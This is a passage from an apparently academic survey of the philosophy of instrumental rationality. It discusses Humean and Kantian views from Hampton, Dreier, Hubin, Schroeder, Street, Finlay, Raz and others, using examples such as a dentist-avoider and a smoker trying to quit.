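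This reply is attractive because both norms concern how a person's own attitudes fit together. The man is wrong about the shop given his other beliefs, and the woman has gone wrong given what she intends. A moral requirement may have no such connection to what a person already believes or wants. The article therefore groups instrumental reasoning with logic rather than with moral reasoning.

Hampton could accept the comparison with logic and still deny that it helps naturalists. It is a truth of logic that if the man's premises are true, the shop is shut, but that truth is about propositions. The claim that he ought not to believe the premises and reject the conclusion is about him, and it needs its own explanation. Psychologists can describe the dispositions that lead people to reason well, but also those that lead them to reason badly, and both are equally natural. If deductive norms have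 authority over us, it is hard to see how that authority could consist in our being disposed to follow them. Since Hampton wanted to show that science depends on such authority, the comparison would give her another example of it.

The comparison is also imperfect in a way that weakens the instrumentalist's case. If the man believes his premises and rejects their conclusion, at least one of his beliefs must be false. That helps to explain what is wrong with his reasoning, since believing something involves taking it to be true. The woman's beliefs, however, may all be true. She will lose the tooth as a result of her conduct, but the instrumentalist still has to explain why that makes her conduct irrational as well as ineffective.

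An instrumentalist could use the comparison between the instrumental principle and the norms of logic to keep moral norms out, rather than to save desire-based naturalism. He could grant that both have authority independent of desire, and add that nobody can do without them. People could not reason at all without the norms of logic or carry out a plan without the instrumental principle, but they can reason and plan perfectly well without accepting any moral requirement. This is the better use of the comparison, although he would still have to explain why being indispensable makes a norm authoritative. Hampton has answered the objection that the authority of moral norms is strange, but not the objection that we have no need of them.

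### Willing the end one judges best

Hampton also had an argument about ends that does not depend on parity. It starts from her account of willing, which Finlay quotes. To will an end, in her sense, a person must want it, sustain a commitment to it through action, and be committed because she judges it best. An instrumentally rational person wills the end that she regards as the best or the only one in the circumstances, and lesser goods do not tempt her away from it.

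This changes what goes wrong when someone neglects the means. Usually, the woman is described as having the end of keeping her tooth and failing to take the means to it. According to Hampton, she wants to keep the tooth and acknowledges that this is the best end open to her, but does not will it. Korsgaard says that Howard wills his survival defectively, whereas Hampton would say that he merely wants it. Hampton's norm meets the violation condition, because people can fail to will what they judge best. But this failure is very close to akrasia, and the norm is no longer mainly about means. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* accordingly cites her book as an example of "a thoroughly non-instrumental view".

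Hampton's account has trouble with people who pursue an end they do not judge best. Suppose a man thinks he should spend the evening with his sick father but resolves to go to a party. He knows he must leave at eight to catch the last bus. At eight he stays on the sofa, although he has not changed his mind about the party. He seems to have failed twice, once by neglecting his father and once by neglecting his own plan. Hampton's norm covers only the first failure, since the party was never the end he judged best. She could reply that he only wanted to go, but he had resolved to go, which is more than wanting to. Finlay objects more generally that her norm is unrecognisable as the instrumental norm and that no Humean would accept it.

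According to Finlay, Hampton, like Korsgaard, also claimed that nobody can formulate a coherent instrumental norm without assuming further norms of reason. Her account of willing suggests one way to support this. Most people have more ends than they can pursue. The woman wants to keep her tooth and also wants to avoid the drill, and she has an excellent means to each end. If she were required only to take the means to her ends, she would have to both go and stay at home. She therefore needs a rule for deciding which end comes first. Hampton's definition gives priority to the end that is "best or strongest in the circumstances", but any such rule is a rule about ends. Hampton (1994) had already criticised the best-known formal theory of how to rank options in *The Failure of Expected-Utility Theory as a Theory of Reason*.

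This problem differs from a complaint that Hubin considers in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality* (2001). Critics say that Humeans can explain how reasons pass from ends to means but not where the reasons for the ends come from, and that Humeans must therefore "go beyond" instrumentalism. Hubin thinks this complaint misunderstands what the Humean theory is for. Even if he is right, and ultimate ends need no reasons behind them, two such ends can still conflict.

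However, a rule for ranking ends need not require anyone to have a particular end. "Pursue whatever you want most" ranks the leek grower's ends without requiring her to care about anything else. Even Hampton's own norm, to will the end one judges best, leaves the judging to the agent, so if the leek grower sincerely judges that growing leeks is best, she obeys the norm by growing them. To criticise her, Hampton would need a standard for the judgement itself, and neither the account of willing nor the need for a ranking provides one.

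## Humean defences of the norm without authoritative ends

A Humean could avoid both Korsgaard's and Hampton's arguments by giving up the instrumental principle, as Finlay does. Most Humeans would rather keep it. They think the woman who stayed away from the dentist has gone wrong even if her ends have no authority. They disagree about the principle's status. James Dreier treats it as the one requirement that does not depend on desire, while Donald Hubin treats it as a standard that has no further grounds. Mark Schroeder thinks that desires can give people reasons without any background norm, and Sharon Street thinks that the principle is part of what it is to value something.

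### The tortoise and the missing premise

Dreier's defence borrows from a dialogue that Lewis Carroll published in 1895. A tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a triangle are equal to the same thing, but he does not yet accept that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles points out that if the two premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The tortoise accepts this as a third premise, but he has not yet accepted that if all three are true, the conclusion must be true. Achilles can add that as a fourth premise, but the tortoise can respond to each new premise in the same way, so the argument never ends.

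The usual moral is that drawing a conclusion from premises is an act, and adding another premise cannot replace it. Korsgaard used the same point against the rationalists.

Philosophers often express this by distinguishing between accepting a rule as a guide to action and accepting it as a mere truth. Simchen, in *Rules and Self-Citation*, argues that a sceptic about inference cannot ultimately rely on that distinction. He prefers to think of rules as representations of behaviour that people use for various theoretical and practical purposes. The practical version of the regress needs only the simpler observation that the tortoise does not lack a premise.

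### Dreier's one exception

Dreier presents the practical version in *Humean Doubts about the Practical Justification of Morality* (1997). Jollimore quotes his means/ends rule in *Why Is Instrumental Rationality Rational* (2005). The rule is roughly that if you desire something and believe that a certain action will bring it about, you ought to perform that action.

Suppose someone asks why he should keep his promises. A Humean can point out that he wants to be trusted, and that people trust those who keep their promises. If he wants neither trust nor anything else that keeping promises would bring, the Humean has no reason to offer him. He would have a reason if he acquired a suitable desire.

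Suppose that Ann, a character in Dreier's argument, is indifferent to the means/ends rule itself. She wants something and sees how to get it, but is not moved to act. A desire to comply with the rule would not help her, just as another premise does not help Lewis Carroll's tortoise, because her trouble is that her desires do not move her to take the means.

Dreier accepts Hampton's conclusion that the authority of the means/ends rule cannot come from a desire. But he thinks this sets the rule apart, because without it no desire would give anyone a reason to do anything. Following the rule is therefore a condition of having reasons at all. No moral principle is such a condition, since a man who cares nothing for promises can still have reasons to look after his garden. Dreier therefore accepts one requirement that does not depend on desire, but denies that this justifies accepting others.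 He also denies, against Korsgaard, that an end needs normative standing before the rule can apply to it.

Dreier can allow that Ann sometimes fails to follow the means-end rule, because wanting something and being moved by it are different. As Jollimore notes, she need not acknowledge the rule, but she must be motivated to act as it requires. If she were never moved to take the means to anything, it would be hard to say what she wanted, and the argument would no longer apply to her.

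However, the rule is easy to satisfy as Dreier words it. Under it, the woman with the bad tooth ought both to go to the dentist and to stay at home, because she has conflicting desires. This "ought" can only mean that she has some reason to do each, so she can stay at home and still act on a reason the rule gives her. Jollimore restates the rule in terms of goals and considers the change insignificant because Humeans use the word "desire" so broadly. But the change matters a good deal for the woman at the roller coaster, who had set out to ride and did not merely want to.

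It is also doubtful that the rule's special position makes it the only requirement. Jollimore compares the practical regress with a parallel one about belief, which is essentially Carroll's. Deductive rules have the same special position among norms for belief, but deduction works only on existing beliefs, which some other method must supply. Few people would conclude that only deduction can make a belief reasonable. Jollimore also compares someone who refuses to accept moral reasons with someone who refuses to believe what science gives good evidence for. It seems a stretch to call the second person irrational in the strict sense, but we may well call him unreasonable. We could say the same of the first, and a moralist might be content with that.

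Kantians will question Dreier's assumption that the man who asked about promises needs a desire before the fact that he promised can count as a reason for him. They think a person can move directly from "I promised" to keeping the promise, just as she moves directly from her end to the means. If they are right, the regress shows that she must act on some consideration without a further premise, but not that the consideration must be a desire.

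Brunero (2005) also rejects Dreier's use of the regress. On his account, being instrumentally rational involves a higher-order commitment to combine willing an end with taking the necessary means. A commitment about how to combine things cannot be one of the things combined, so adding it to them does not help. The wide-scope view takes up this idea of a requirement on combinations. But the same is true of a commitment to combine other attitudes, such as judging an action best and intending it, so the regress does not single out the instrumental principle that Humeans favour. The matter is not settled, since *What Carroll's Tortoise Actually Proves* (2013), which follows up Brunero's discussion, rejects two existing suggestions about what such regresses prove and defends a third.

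Peter Railton's essay *On the Hypothetical and Non-Hypothetical in Reasoning about Belief and Action* appeared in the same 1997 collection as Dreier's and Korsgaard's. Railton uses Carroll's dialogue to make a point about belief as well as action. He argues that someone who gave no weight to evidence would hardly have beliefs, and someone who gave no weight to her ends in deliberating would hardly have ends. So some of what we do in reasoning cannot depend on having a further goal it serves.

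This leaves room for failure, because a person may give an end some weight and still act out of fear instead. But it offers the Humean less than Dreier does. It includes other norms alongside the means-end norm from the start, and the means-end norm is necessary only in the sense that one must do certain things to be a believer or an agent. Kantians who try to derive norms from the nature of agency start from much the same thought, but they expect to derive more from it.

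### Hubin and the end of justification

Hubin's *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality* begins with a king in Saint-Exupéry's *The Little Prince* who insists that everyone obey him. Asked to command a sunset, he consults an almanac and promises to command it at about twenty to eight that evening. Korsgaard charges that a Humean theory of practical reason is like this king, whom nobody disobeys but who has no authority.

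Hubin agrees that a norm must not be like this, but he thinks the violation condition misidentifies the fault. In Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, people believed they were giving painful electric shocks to a stranger, but nobody received any. Someone who refused to press the switch because it is wrong to harm innocent people was guided by that norm, although nothing he could have done with the switch would have broken it. The king's fault is that he fits his commands to what his subjects will do anyway.

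Hubin sees no reason for a Humean to infer people's ends from their behaviour, which would be the king's mistake. He suggests that a person's ends are the states of affairs she values in themselves. He uses the example of Amelia, who has an overbearing mother, to illustrate the difference between these ends and those inferred from behaviour.

Amelia may want to avoid conflict and yet predictably say things that provoke it. She says them voluntarily, but she is not pursuing conflict, and her desire to avoid it gives her a reason to keep quiet. Or she may be pursuing harmony because she believes it will lead to a healthier relationship, when only standing up to her mother would do that. Then she has reason to pursue something else. Hubin even finds a way to criticise what she values for its own sake. If a healthy relationship is out of reach, and valuing one will keep her wasting time that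 her other ends need, she has an instrumental reason to try to stop valuing it.

Not all of these are cases of practical irrationality. Hubin concedes that if Amelia believes harmony will work, her failure to change course is not a defect in her practical reasoning, and she is more like the man drinking vinegar than like Howard. But Hubin's account of ends allows Howard to be irrational. Howard may value twenty more years of life far above avoiding a needle, and know what the injections would do, yet still act to avoid the needle. In *What's Special about Humeanism* (1999), Hubin calls the possibility of true practical irrationality undeniable, since people sometimes have no motivation to do what they judge they have most reason to do. He therefore rejects the premise that, for a Humean, a person's end is whatever moves her most strongly.

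Korsgaard had already argued that a Humean who appeals to what Howard really wants must add that people ought to pursue what they really want, which is a requirement about ends. Hubin replies that this supposed addition only repeats the Humean theory. But he finds a better objection behind it, that Humeans cannot say where the reasons for ends come from. If an end can pass on a reason only when there is a reason for that end, and there are no reasons for ultimate ends, then there are no reasons to pass on.

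Hubin answers by giving up the idea that an end needs a reason behind it. He takes his model from legal positivism, the view that law is solely a human product. A by-law is valid because a statute authorises it, the statute is valid because of some more basic law, and this chain cannot go on for ever. Hans Kelsen thought that the most basic norm had to be valid as well, and could say only that we presuppose its validity. H. L. A. Hart thought that Kelsen had misunderstood validity. On his view, the basic rule of a legal system supplies the test of validity for the other rules, and is itself neither valid nor invalid. It is in force because people accept it. Hart compared worrying about its validity to wondering whether the standard metre bar in Paris is correct.

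For Hubin, Amelia's ultimate ends are like Hart's basic rule. They are brute facts about her psychology, neither rational nor irrational in themselves, and an action's being rationally advisable for her consists in its being suitably related to them. Hubin thus rejects Korsgaard's claim that ends must have normative standing before they can support a requirement on means.

Hubin can hold this view only by lowering the standing of the requirement. A person can admit that she has a legal reason to do something and rightly think that reason unimportant in deciding what to do. Hubin accepts the same about rational advisability. He would urge people whose fundamental values are Nazi ones to act against their reasons, in his sense of the term. So when we tell Howard that the injections are advisable, we tell him what his values recommend, and this leaves open what he should do. Hampton asked where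 the instrumental norm gets its authority, and Hubin replies that it has less authority than she supposed.

That may be enough for Howard, since the values are his own and he presumably wants to live by them. But it is not the unconditional "ought" that most people hear in "you ought to see a dentist".

Hubin's treatment of unwelcome means raises a different worry. In the 1999 article he imagines a man who desperately wants the respect of his estranged brother. A psychosurgeon offers to produce it by operating on the brother's brain. The man seems to have no reason to accept, although accepting would get him the respect. Hubin says the man wanted his brother's respect in some ordinary form, perhaps as something he had earned, rather than respect of any kind, whatever it took, so the operation is not a means to his end.

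This is surely the right thing to say about the brother, but the woman who missed her appointment could likewise tell us that she never wanted to keep her tooth by having it drilled. If that were always a good answer, nobody could fail to take the means to an end. Hubin prevents this by having the agent's own values determine how finely we should describe her end, so the description has to fit what she valued and not what she later did. The woman's regret on Saturday would be some evidence that she had wanted to keep the tooth even if it had to be drilled.

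### Schroeder and the background norm

Hampton assumed that if a desire gives someone a reason, some norm must give the desire its authority. Schroeder denies this.

In *Instrumental Mythology*, Schroeder (2005) states the principle usually in dispute: if someone has an end and an action is necessary to achieve it, there is a reason for her to perform that action. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thinks the principle is false and calls instrumental reasons a myth. Schroeder states a Humean view most fully in his book *Slaves of the Passions* (2007).

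Schroeder thinks that for a fact to be a reason for someone to do something is for it to help explain why doing it would promote something she desires. The woman's reason to see a dentist is that the dentist can treat the infection, and this is a reason for her because she wants to keep her tooth. It is natural to add that people have a reason to do what will get them what they want, but this looks like a norm that applied to her before she wanted anything, and we can ask Hampton's question about it. Schroeder thinks the explanation is complete without that addition.

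On Schroeder's view, the general truth that people have reasons to promote what they desire sums up the particular cases and gives them no authority. In a roughly similar way, a man becomes an uncle when his sister has a child, and no further law is needed to make him one, because having a sister with a child is one way of being an uncle.

Failure is easy to describe on this account, because the woman has her reason whether or not she acts on it. It is harder to say what she has violated, since she also has a reason to stay at home, namely that she wants to avoid the drill. Schroeder denies that the weight of a reason simply follows the strength of the desire behind it, so he need not say that the stronger desire always gives the better reason, but he then needs a separate account of weight.

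Even with that account, he would have explained only what the woman has most reason to do, which is not quite what the instrumental principle is about. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man's strongest desire is for health, but out of habit he intends to smoke and believes he must light up to do so. On a simple desire-based theory, he ought not to intend to light up. But if he intends to smoke and does not intend to light up, his attitudes fail to fit together, and a theory of reasons alone does not explain what is wrong with that.

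The best-known objection to the view is that it creates too many reasons. Suppose someone wants to improve her college's policy, any change needs unanimous approval, and one old don resists every change. Killing him is then necessary to her end, so the view implies that she has a reason to kill him. Many people would deny that she has any such reason. Schroeder and Raz both suggest that such claims sound wrong because there is normally no point in mentioning a reason that others vastly outweigh. The encyclopedia notes that Gertken and Kiesewetter have since argued against this explanation. Hubin gives a similar defence in the case of a parched hiker who can have a cold ale if he hands the Devil the soul of his child. Hubin thinks the hiker has a reason to accept, but that other reasons far outweigh it.

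A deeper doubt is whether desires are the right sort of thing to give reasons. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined being disposed to turn on any radio he saw was off, and could not see how this gave him even a slight reason to do so. Hubin replies that no Humean takes a desire to be merely a disposition to act, since people can be disposed to do things they don't value at all, such as falling asleep at department meetings.

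But Hubin suspects that Quinn would have been no more impressed if the radio man also regretted missed opportunities and felt warmly towards radios that were playing. The two sides seem to have run out of arguments. Quinn's doubt about the radios does not look like a failure to understand a word, as it would if he doubted that a man whose sister has a child is an uncle. So Schroeder must win people over by how much his account explains.

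### Street and the dilemma put to her

Street's Humean constructivism comes closer to Korsgaard's view. Constructivists hold that there are no truths about reasons independent of what people value, and that what a person has reason to do depends on what follows from the standpoint of someone who already values things. Kantian constructivists believe that some moral values follow from the standpoint of any agent. Street doubts this. She thinks the content of a person's reasons always comes from the particular things that person happens to value.

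For Street, the instrumental principle is a conceptual truth about valuing. Judging that one has a reason for an end already involves accepting reasons for the means, so the principle needs no outside support. If a woman says, fully aware of what she is saying, that she has conclusive reason to keep her tooth, that only a dentist can save it, and that she has no reason at all to see a dentist, we should doubt that she really thinks she has reason to keep the tooth.

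So Street can grant Korsgaard that a person's ends have normative standing for that person, because valuing the tooth involves taking oneself to have a reason to keep it. But Street rejects Korsgaard's next step, that ends can have this standing only if reason requires us to adopt certain ends. For Street, valuing something is enough to give it standing, and people value very different things.

On this view, someone who values an end judges that she has a reason to take the means when she clearly sees the connection between them. This leaves room for failure, which would be impossible if everyone who valued an end took the means. She may miss the connection, or see it and still not act, and either way she fails by the standard of her own values. Someone who clearly sees the connection and sincerely denies that she has any reason to take the means does not violate the principle, because she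 does not value the end.

Street also has to accept that people with cruel values can have good reason to act on them. She allows that a perfectly coherent Caligula who valued torturing others above everything else would have most reason to torture them.

Street argues for her view largely by attacking the Kantian alternative. When Kantians claim that any agent must value her own humanity, Street asks what kind of "must" they mean. If the claim is an independent truth about what people have reason to do, constructivists are not entitled to assume it. If it is like "a parent must have a child", it is only part of the definition of "agent" and gives nobody a reason for anything.

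A Kantian can reply that the instrumental principle, which Street accepts, gives some of the same reasons to everyone who has any ends. Some things may be necessary for pursuing any end at all, such as being alive and having a certain amount of freedom. If people have reason to take the necessary means to their ends, then everyone who has ends has reason to secure these things. Street then faces a dilemma. If she gives up the instrumental principle, she gives up her own account of reasons, and since she also rejects independent truths about reasons, she becomes a sceptic. If she keeps it, she must admit that the Kantian project makes sense, and she loses her main argument for being a Humean.

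It is not obvious that keeping the principle should worry Street. A person's reason to stay alive comes from whatever ends they have, and lasts only as long as those ends require. Someone whose only remaining end is to die has reason to live just long enough to bring that about. A mother who throws herself in front of a lorry to save her child must be alive to do it, but achieves her end by dying. Street could call such reasons universal, since everyone with ends has some version of them, and still say that their force comes entirely from what each person contingently values. Freedom may be a better candidate than life, but how much of it a person needs depends on what they are trying to do. So far, the argument shows only that Caligula has reason to protect his own life and freedom, and the Kantian needs a separate argument to show that he must respect other people's.

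The dilemma is also of little use to Korsgaard. A Kantian who poses it to Street has to assume that the instrumental principle can give people reasons before anyone has shown that their ends are good, but Korsgaard wrote that the principle "cannot stand alone".

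## The reply that no norm of instrumental reason exists

Dreier and Hubin try to show how the instrumental principle could apply to someone whose ends have no authority. Finlay thinks there is no such principle. Korsgaard and Hampton argue that anyone who believes reason requires us to take the means to our ends must also believe in further requirements of reason. Finlay is willing to grant this, but he sees no further requirements, so he concludes that reason does not require us to take the means either.

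### Four versions of the norm

Finlay sets two tests for a command of reason, the violation condition and what he calls the reasonable expectation criterion. The second requires that people be able to see by reasoning that the command is legitimate, and that nobody be able to raise an intelligible challenge to it. This distinguishes commands of reason from those of a god, who could issue orders whose point nobody understands. Finlay starts with a crude version of the instrumental principle and revises it three times, looking for one that passes both tests.

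- IN(1): If you desire an end and an action is a means to it, you ought to perform that action.
- IN(2): If you desire an end and believe that an action is the necessary means and that you can perform it, you ought to perform it.
- IN(3): If at some time you desire an end and have that belief about an action, you ought at that time either to try to perform it or to stop desiring the end.
- IN(4): If at some time you intend to achieve an end and have that belief about an action, you ought at that time either to intend to perform it or to stop intending the end.

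IN(1) is unreasonable because it requires superhuman feats, actions whose usefulness the agent knows nothing about, and every available means to the same end. IN(2) drops these requirements but is still unreasonable when the means are terrible. Suppose a man's end is to give his wife a sapphire ring for their anniversary, and he discovers he can get one only by stealing it. According to IN(2), he ought to steal it. The reasonable thing is to give up on the ring, and IN(3) allows him to do that. It also requires him only to try.

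People cannot drop a desire just by choosing to, yet under IN(3) the man who despairs of world peace would have to stop valuing it or be irrational. IN(3) also offers no guidance on a particular means until every alternative is gone, so people who like to get things done early would neither follow nor break it. IN(4) solves both problems by replacing desires and attempts with intentions. Someone who forms a plan on Monday can already intend the step she will take on Thursday.

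IN(4) may seem too lenient, since it requires people only to intend the means, not to act. Finlay replies that intending to do something now is already exerting yourself to do it. Someone can intend an action without yet trying only when the action lies in the future. This reply matters for the rest of his argument because it rules out the case of someone who intends to get into the roller coaster car now but makes no attempt to.

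### Why Finlay thinks nobody can break it

Finlay believes that IN(4) passes the test of reasonableness but fails the violation condition. He argues that intending an end and intending the necessary means to it both consist in intending to act so as to bring the end about. They are the same intention described in two ways, so nobody can intend the end without intending the means.

This shows only that someone who intends an end intends the necessary means, whatever they are. It does not yet show that she intends the particular action she believes to be necessary, because whether we intend an action depends on how we think of it. In Finlay's example, he turns on a light to spot the kitten on the floor and avoid stepping on it, knowing that this will also startle the fish. Turning on the light and startling the fish are the same action, but he does not intend to startle the fish.

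To close this gap, Finlay compares an intention to automatic targeting, because an intention disposes a person to keep adjusting her efforts towards a certain result. The man who intends to see the kitten will look for a torch if the bulb is dead, but he will not try again to startle the fish if they stay calm. His belief that he must light the room to see the kitten picks out the feature of his action that matters for his end. As long as he has that belief, his efforts to do what is necessary will be efforts to light the room, and on Finlay's account this is what it is to intend to light it. So anyone who intends an end already intends the means she believes necessary. Finlay suggests that IN(4) seems undeniable because we cannot fail to comply with it.

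The comparison with targeting may not support so strong a conclusion. People and things can have dispositions that do not operate on a given occasion. A wine glass wrapped in foam is still fragile, although it survives a fall. Similarly, a woman might still intend to keep her tooth even though fear prevents that intention from producing an intention to see the dentist. Finlay has a fallback argument that does not require her to form the second intention. It holds that someone who intends an end now and believes that she must act now to achieve it will knowingly do what is necessary, unless something thwarts her attempt. But this argument assumes that intending to act now is already trying to act, which a defender of the norm can reject.

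The argument also covers only necessary means. Someone might take a slow bus despite knowing that a faster one leaves from the same stop and having no reason to prefer the slow one. Finlay admits that this may be instrumentally irrational and that it gives his opponents a way to resist his argument. He says that with more space he would argue that this kind of irrationality is also impossible.

Lee (2018), in *Willing the End Means Willing the Means*, attributes a similar idea to Kant. Kant wrote that whoever wills the end wills the means, insofar as reason has decisive influence on him. Most commentators think he was stating a norm. On what Lee calls the resolute reading, he was only describing what it is to will an end, which is to will that you take whatever steps it requires. The clause about reason, on this reading, refers to your knowledge of the means. Once you know the means, you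 do not count as willing the end unless you will them too.

Finlay reads Kant in the usual way and thinks the proposition is true even without the clause. Lee does not share his scepticism, and argues that the resolute reading leaves instrumental irrationality possible. The irrationality might lie in how a person gives up the end, but it could not consist in willing an end while refusing the known means. If the resolute reading is right, rationalists who say Humeans already accept one general command of pure reason cannot cite this passage as Kant's statement of that command.

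### An "ought" for every end

If nobody can knowingly neglect the necessary means to an end, it is puzzling that we seem to tell one another to take them. Finlay thinks that when we say "if you want to keep that tooth, you ought to see a dentist", we are telling someone what the means are, or prodding her to make up her mind, rather than telling her to take them.

On his account, "ought" is end-relational, meaning that anyone who uses it presupposes some end and recommends what would serve that end. For example, someone watching a crime documentary may exclaim that the murderer should have used a gun. She is making a judgment relative to the murderer's aim, without reporting a command of reason or approving of the murder.

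People often fail to do what they ought to do in this sense, because they may not know the means or may be mistaken about them. The woman ought to see a dentist even if she has never heard of dentists. The end need only be something the person desires, and the means need not be the only one available. We can tell a traveller that if she wants to see Alaska she ought to fly, but may also go by sea. Finlay argues that we could not add this "may" if "ought" reported a command.

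This lets Finlay answer Hampton's claim that no desire could be the source of the instrumental "ought". He replies that the source is whichever desire sets the end. A person ought to go to the dentist relative to her wish to keep her tooth, and she ought to buy seeds relative to her interest in leeks. Everyone has a mother, but it does not follow that one woman is everyone's mother. Similarly, for every end there is an "ought" that applies to the means to it, but it does not follow that a single "ought" applies to the means to every end.

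Finlay accepts the corresponding general truth, IN(5), that anyone who desires something ought, relative to that desire, to take the means to it. He denies that IN(5) has any authority. It only generalises over particular "oughts", each of which matters to a person as far as she cares about the end.

A drawback is that the woman also ought to stay at home, relative to her wish to avoid the drill. Finlay can still call her irrational in an everyday sense. His example is a football player who loses his temper and commits a foul, so that his team loses a game he wanted to win. Finlay suggests that people call this irrational because they judge it by the player's calmer and more lasting desires. That seems right about the player, but Howard's case is harder because a horror of needles may last as long as the wish to live. Finlay could say that only the wish to live survives reflection, but he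 would then have to explain why reflection should favour it without appealing to better reasons.

### Failure without a special norm

Joseph Raz also thinks there is no distinct norm of instrumental rationality, but he allows that failure is possible. In *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality* (2005), he first separates people's reasons for taking means from the ends they happen to have. He imagines Annabel, who cares only about her career and has a two-year-old child to look after. She has a reason to feed the child, and so a reason to buy food, although feeding the child is not one of her ends. Deciding to kill someone, however, does not give a person a reason to buy poison. Raz's "facilitative principle" is that when we have an undefeated reason to do something, we have a reason to take any one of the sets of steps that would make it possible.

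The reply must still account for a would-be murderer who dithers until his intended victim has left the country. He had no reason to buy the poison, and everyone is better off because he didn't, yet something was wrong with his conduct. According to Raz, he malfunctioned, because his capacity to make and carry out decisions failed, as it might have if he had been planning a birthday party. In *Comment on Raz*, Wallace (2005) describes virtues of agency, which are dispositions that generally help people achieve what they set out to do.

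But these capacities can fail even when no means are involved. Suppose a teacher believes that he ought to care how well he teaches, but doesn't. His will is weak with regard to an end. If he does care, but never writes the comments on essays that he thinks are essential to teaching well, his will is weak with regard to means. Raz thinks the teacher falls short of the same standard in both cases. Chronic indecision can also prevent people from either adopting ends or pursuing them. So Raz concludes that no standard applies specifically to the relation between means and ends, and that instrumental rationality as philosophers usually conceive it is a myth.

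David Sobel draws a milder conclusion from the same examples. In *Instrumental Rationality: Not Dead Yet* (2005), he suggests widening the category to include all failures to follow one's own recommendations, whether they concern means or ends. We can tell that someone has failed to follow her own advice without knowing whether the advice was good, just as we can tell that an argument is invalid without knowing whether its premises are true. Sobel thinks this makes the wider category distinctive and relatively uncontroversial. He adds that Raz's indecisive person may be failing to take the means to her ends after all, if one of those ends is to avoid wasting time.

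Sobel also considers whether Raz could explain rationality as the attempt to pursue what one believes to be valuable. In his example, you think it would be crazy to go to a party, decide to go anyway, and forget to bring beer. You have made a practical mistake, even though you saw no value in going. Finlay could attribute the missing beer to a lapse of memory. But if you remembered the beer and still left it in the fridge, Sobel and Finlay would again disagree about whether you still intended to bring it.

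Schroeder argues that Raz cannot deny that ends give people reasons. According to Raz, if you have a reason to buy milk and the shop stocks two brands, you have a reason to buy each, though not to buy both. If there is any reason to function properly, the same principle gives someone who has an end a reason to take the means, since taking them is one way of functioning properly. An aspiring axe-murderer would then have a reason to practise his swing. Schroeder is prepared to accept such reasons because he thinks reasons can be extremely weak, like the reason he thinks you have to eat your car because it contains your recommended daily allowance of iron.

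Raz replied in *Instrumental Rationality: A Reprise* (2005) that having an end without intending the means is not always a malfunction. In his example, he had decided two weeks earlier to visit a friend in Covent Garden that night. With two hours to go, he had not decided how to get there and did not need to. This reply corrects Schroeder's description of Raz's view but does not fully answer the objection. When a failure to take the means is a malfunction, Schroeder can still ask whether there was a reason to avoid it.

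Raz's position does not help the instrumentalist, because he believes that our goals affect our reasons only if those goals are worth pursuing. He says he is close to Korsgaard on this point.

Kurt Sylvan also wants to do without the category, for a different reason. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* reserves the word "instrumental" for reasoning that starts from an end to be brought about and concludes with an intention to use something as a means to it, as when someone decides to pursue disarmament to bring about peace. Philosophers also apply the word to other kinds of reasoning. Someone who intends to respect a friend's privacy may decide to knock before entering. Knocking is what respecting his privacy involves at that moment, rather than a means of bringing about a state of affairs in which his privacy is respected. Likewise, a diner who wants something light and vegetarian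 may choose the only salad on the menu and want it for its own sake.

Sylvan proposes that even where we can describe a person's reasoning in terms of means and ends, her intention is rational because it expresses how she values something, and that we should look at what she acts for the sake of. This works well for the knock. It is less clear what it adds in the case of the bad tooth, where seeing the dentist is plainly a means. Presumably the woman who stays at home fails to act for the sake of something she values. Sylvan does not deny that rationality requires a person's attitudes to fit together, so a Kantian can ask what gives this requirement its authority, just as she asked about the instrumental norm.

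### The smoker who lights another cigarette

Raz and Sobel assume that people sometimes fail to pursue ends they still have. So do most reference works. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rationality, instrumental* (2012) calls it irrational for someone who decides to give up smoking to take no means to that end. Finlay uses the addicted smoker as his test case because so many philosophers treat such a smoker as the paradigm of instrumental irrationality.

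Finlay points out that a smoker who has resolved to quit can light another cigarette without acting against his end, since he can still give up tomorrow. The two conflict only if he has resolved never to smoke again after a certain time and that time has passed. Finlay says he cannot imagine such a smoker lighting up while still intending never to smoke again. He can easily imagine the smoker giving up the resolution, perhaps in self-disgust, or replacing it with a new one to make this cigarette the last. The smoker might even tell himself that the deadline has not yet passed in the Pacific time zone. He may still wish that he did not smoke, but he can wish this without intending to stop.

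Finlay says much the same about the woman who walks away from the roller coaster, whom Korsgaard describes as failing to do what she has willed. He sees no sign that the woman is still resolved to ride when she turns away in terror. Violent emotions can also make people forget what they know, and he notes that four of the five ways Korsgaard says such states make us irrational involve being unaware of our reasons. In those cases the person's fault is this lack of awareness, and she does not knowingly pass up the means.

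The rationalist can point to the smoker's other behaviour. Suppose that as he lights the cigarette he is still wearing a nicotine patch, and he has a clinic appointment that afternoon which he has no thought of cancelling. This behaviour makes much more sense if he still intends to quit than if he has dropped the plan. Finlay could say that he now intends to quit after this cigarette. Perhaps he does, but he may have formed no such intention, and only Finlay's theory requires us to suppose that he has.

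Raz offers a principled basis for the rationalist's description. Having an end can be as simple as intending to drink from the glass on your desk. If you don't reach for it, and feel no conflict about that, drinking from it is hardly your end. But most ends involve many dispositions, beliefs and feelings over a long period, and you can still have the end when some of these don't fit it. On this view, the smoker's guilt, patch and appointment may show that he still has the end. Finlay objects that people also feel guilt and conflict about ends that they merely desire, or believe they ought to have adopted. This weakens the evidence from guilt, but the appointment is harder to explain in this way.

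In his reply to critics, Raz describes another smoker, whose case is a problem for both sides. The man has tried and failed to cut down gradually, and he now believes that the only way to quit is to stop altogether. He still has the goal of quitting, but he is working up the resolve to adopt this plan. If Raz is right, the man has an end and does not yet intend what he believes to be the only means to it, which Finlay says is impossible. Yet Raz does not think the man is irrational, since it may be useful to build up his resolve first. So the rationalist needs a case in which someone intends the end but not the means and can no longer wait, as at the last appointment before the woman loses her tooth.

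One could avoid these puzzles by saying that what a person wills depends on her past resolutions. Henry Sidgwick thought it irrational to act against an earlier resolve that one has not consciously cancelled. People can obviously do this, but Finlay doubts that there is anything wrong with it. If he resolved as a child never to make his own children eat vegetables and then never thought about it again, he is surely not irrational when he tells his daughter to eat hers.

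A more recent intention that has been forgotten is a harder case for Finlay. We say that people intend things they are not thinking about, so a woman might intend to see the dentist on Friday and miss the appointment while reading a novel. He suggests that this may be a failure of memory, or that she does not really have the intention at that moment. He also points out that the standard examples are different, since nobody thinks the smoker has forgotten that he was giving up.

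### What the gap between intention and behaviour shows

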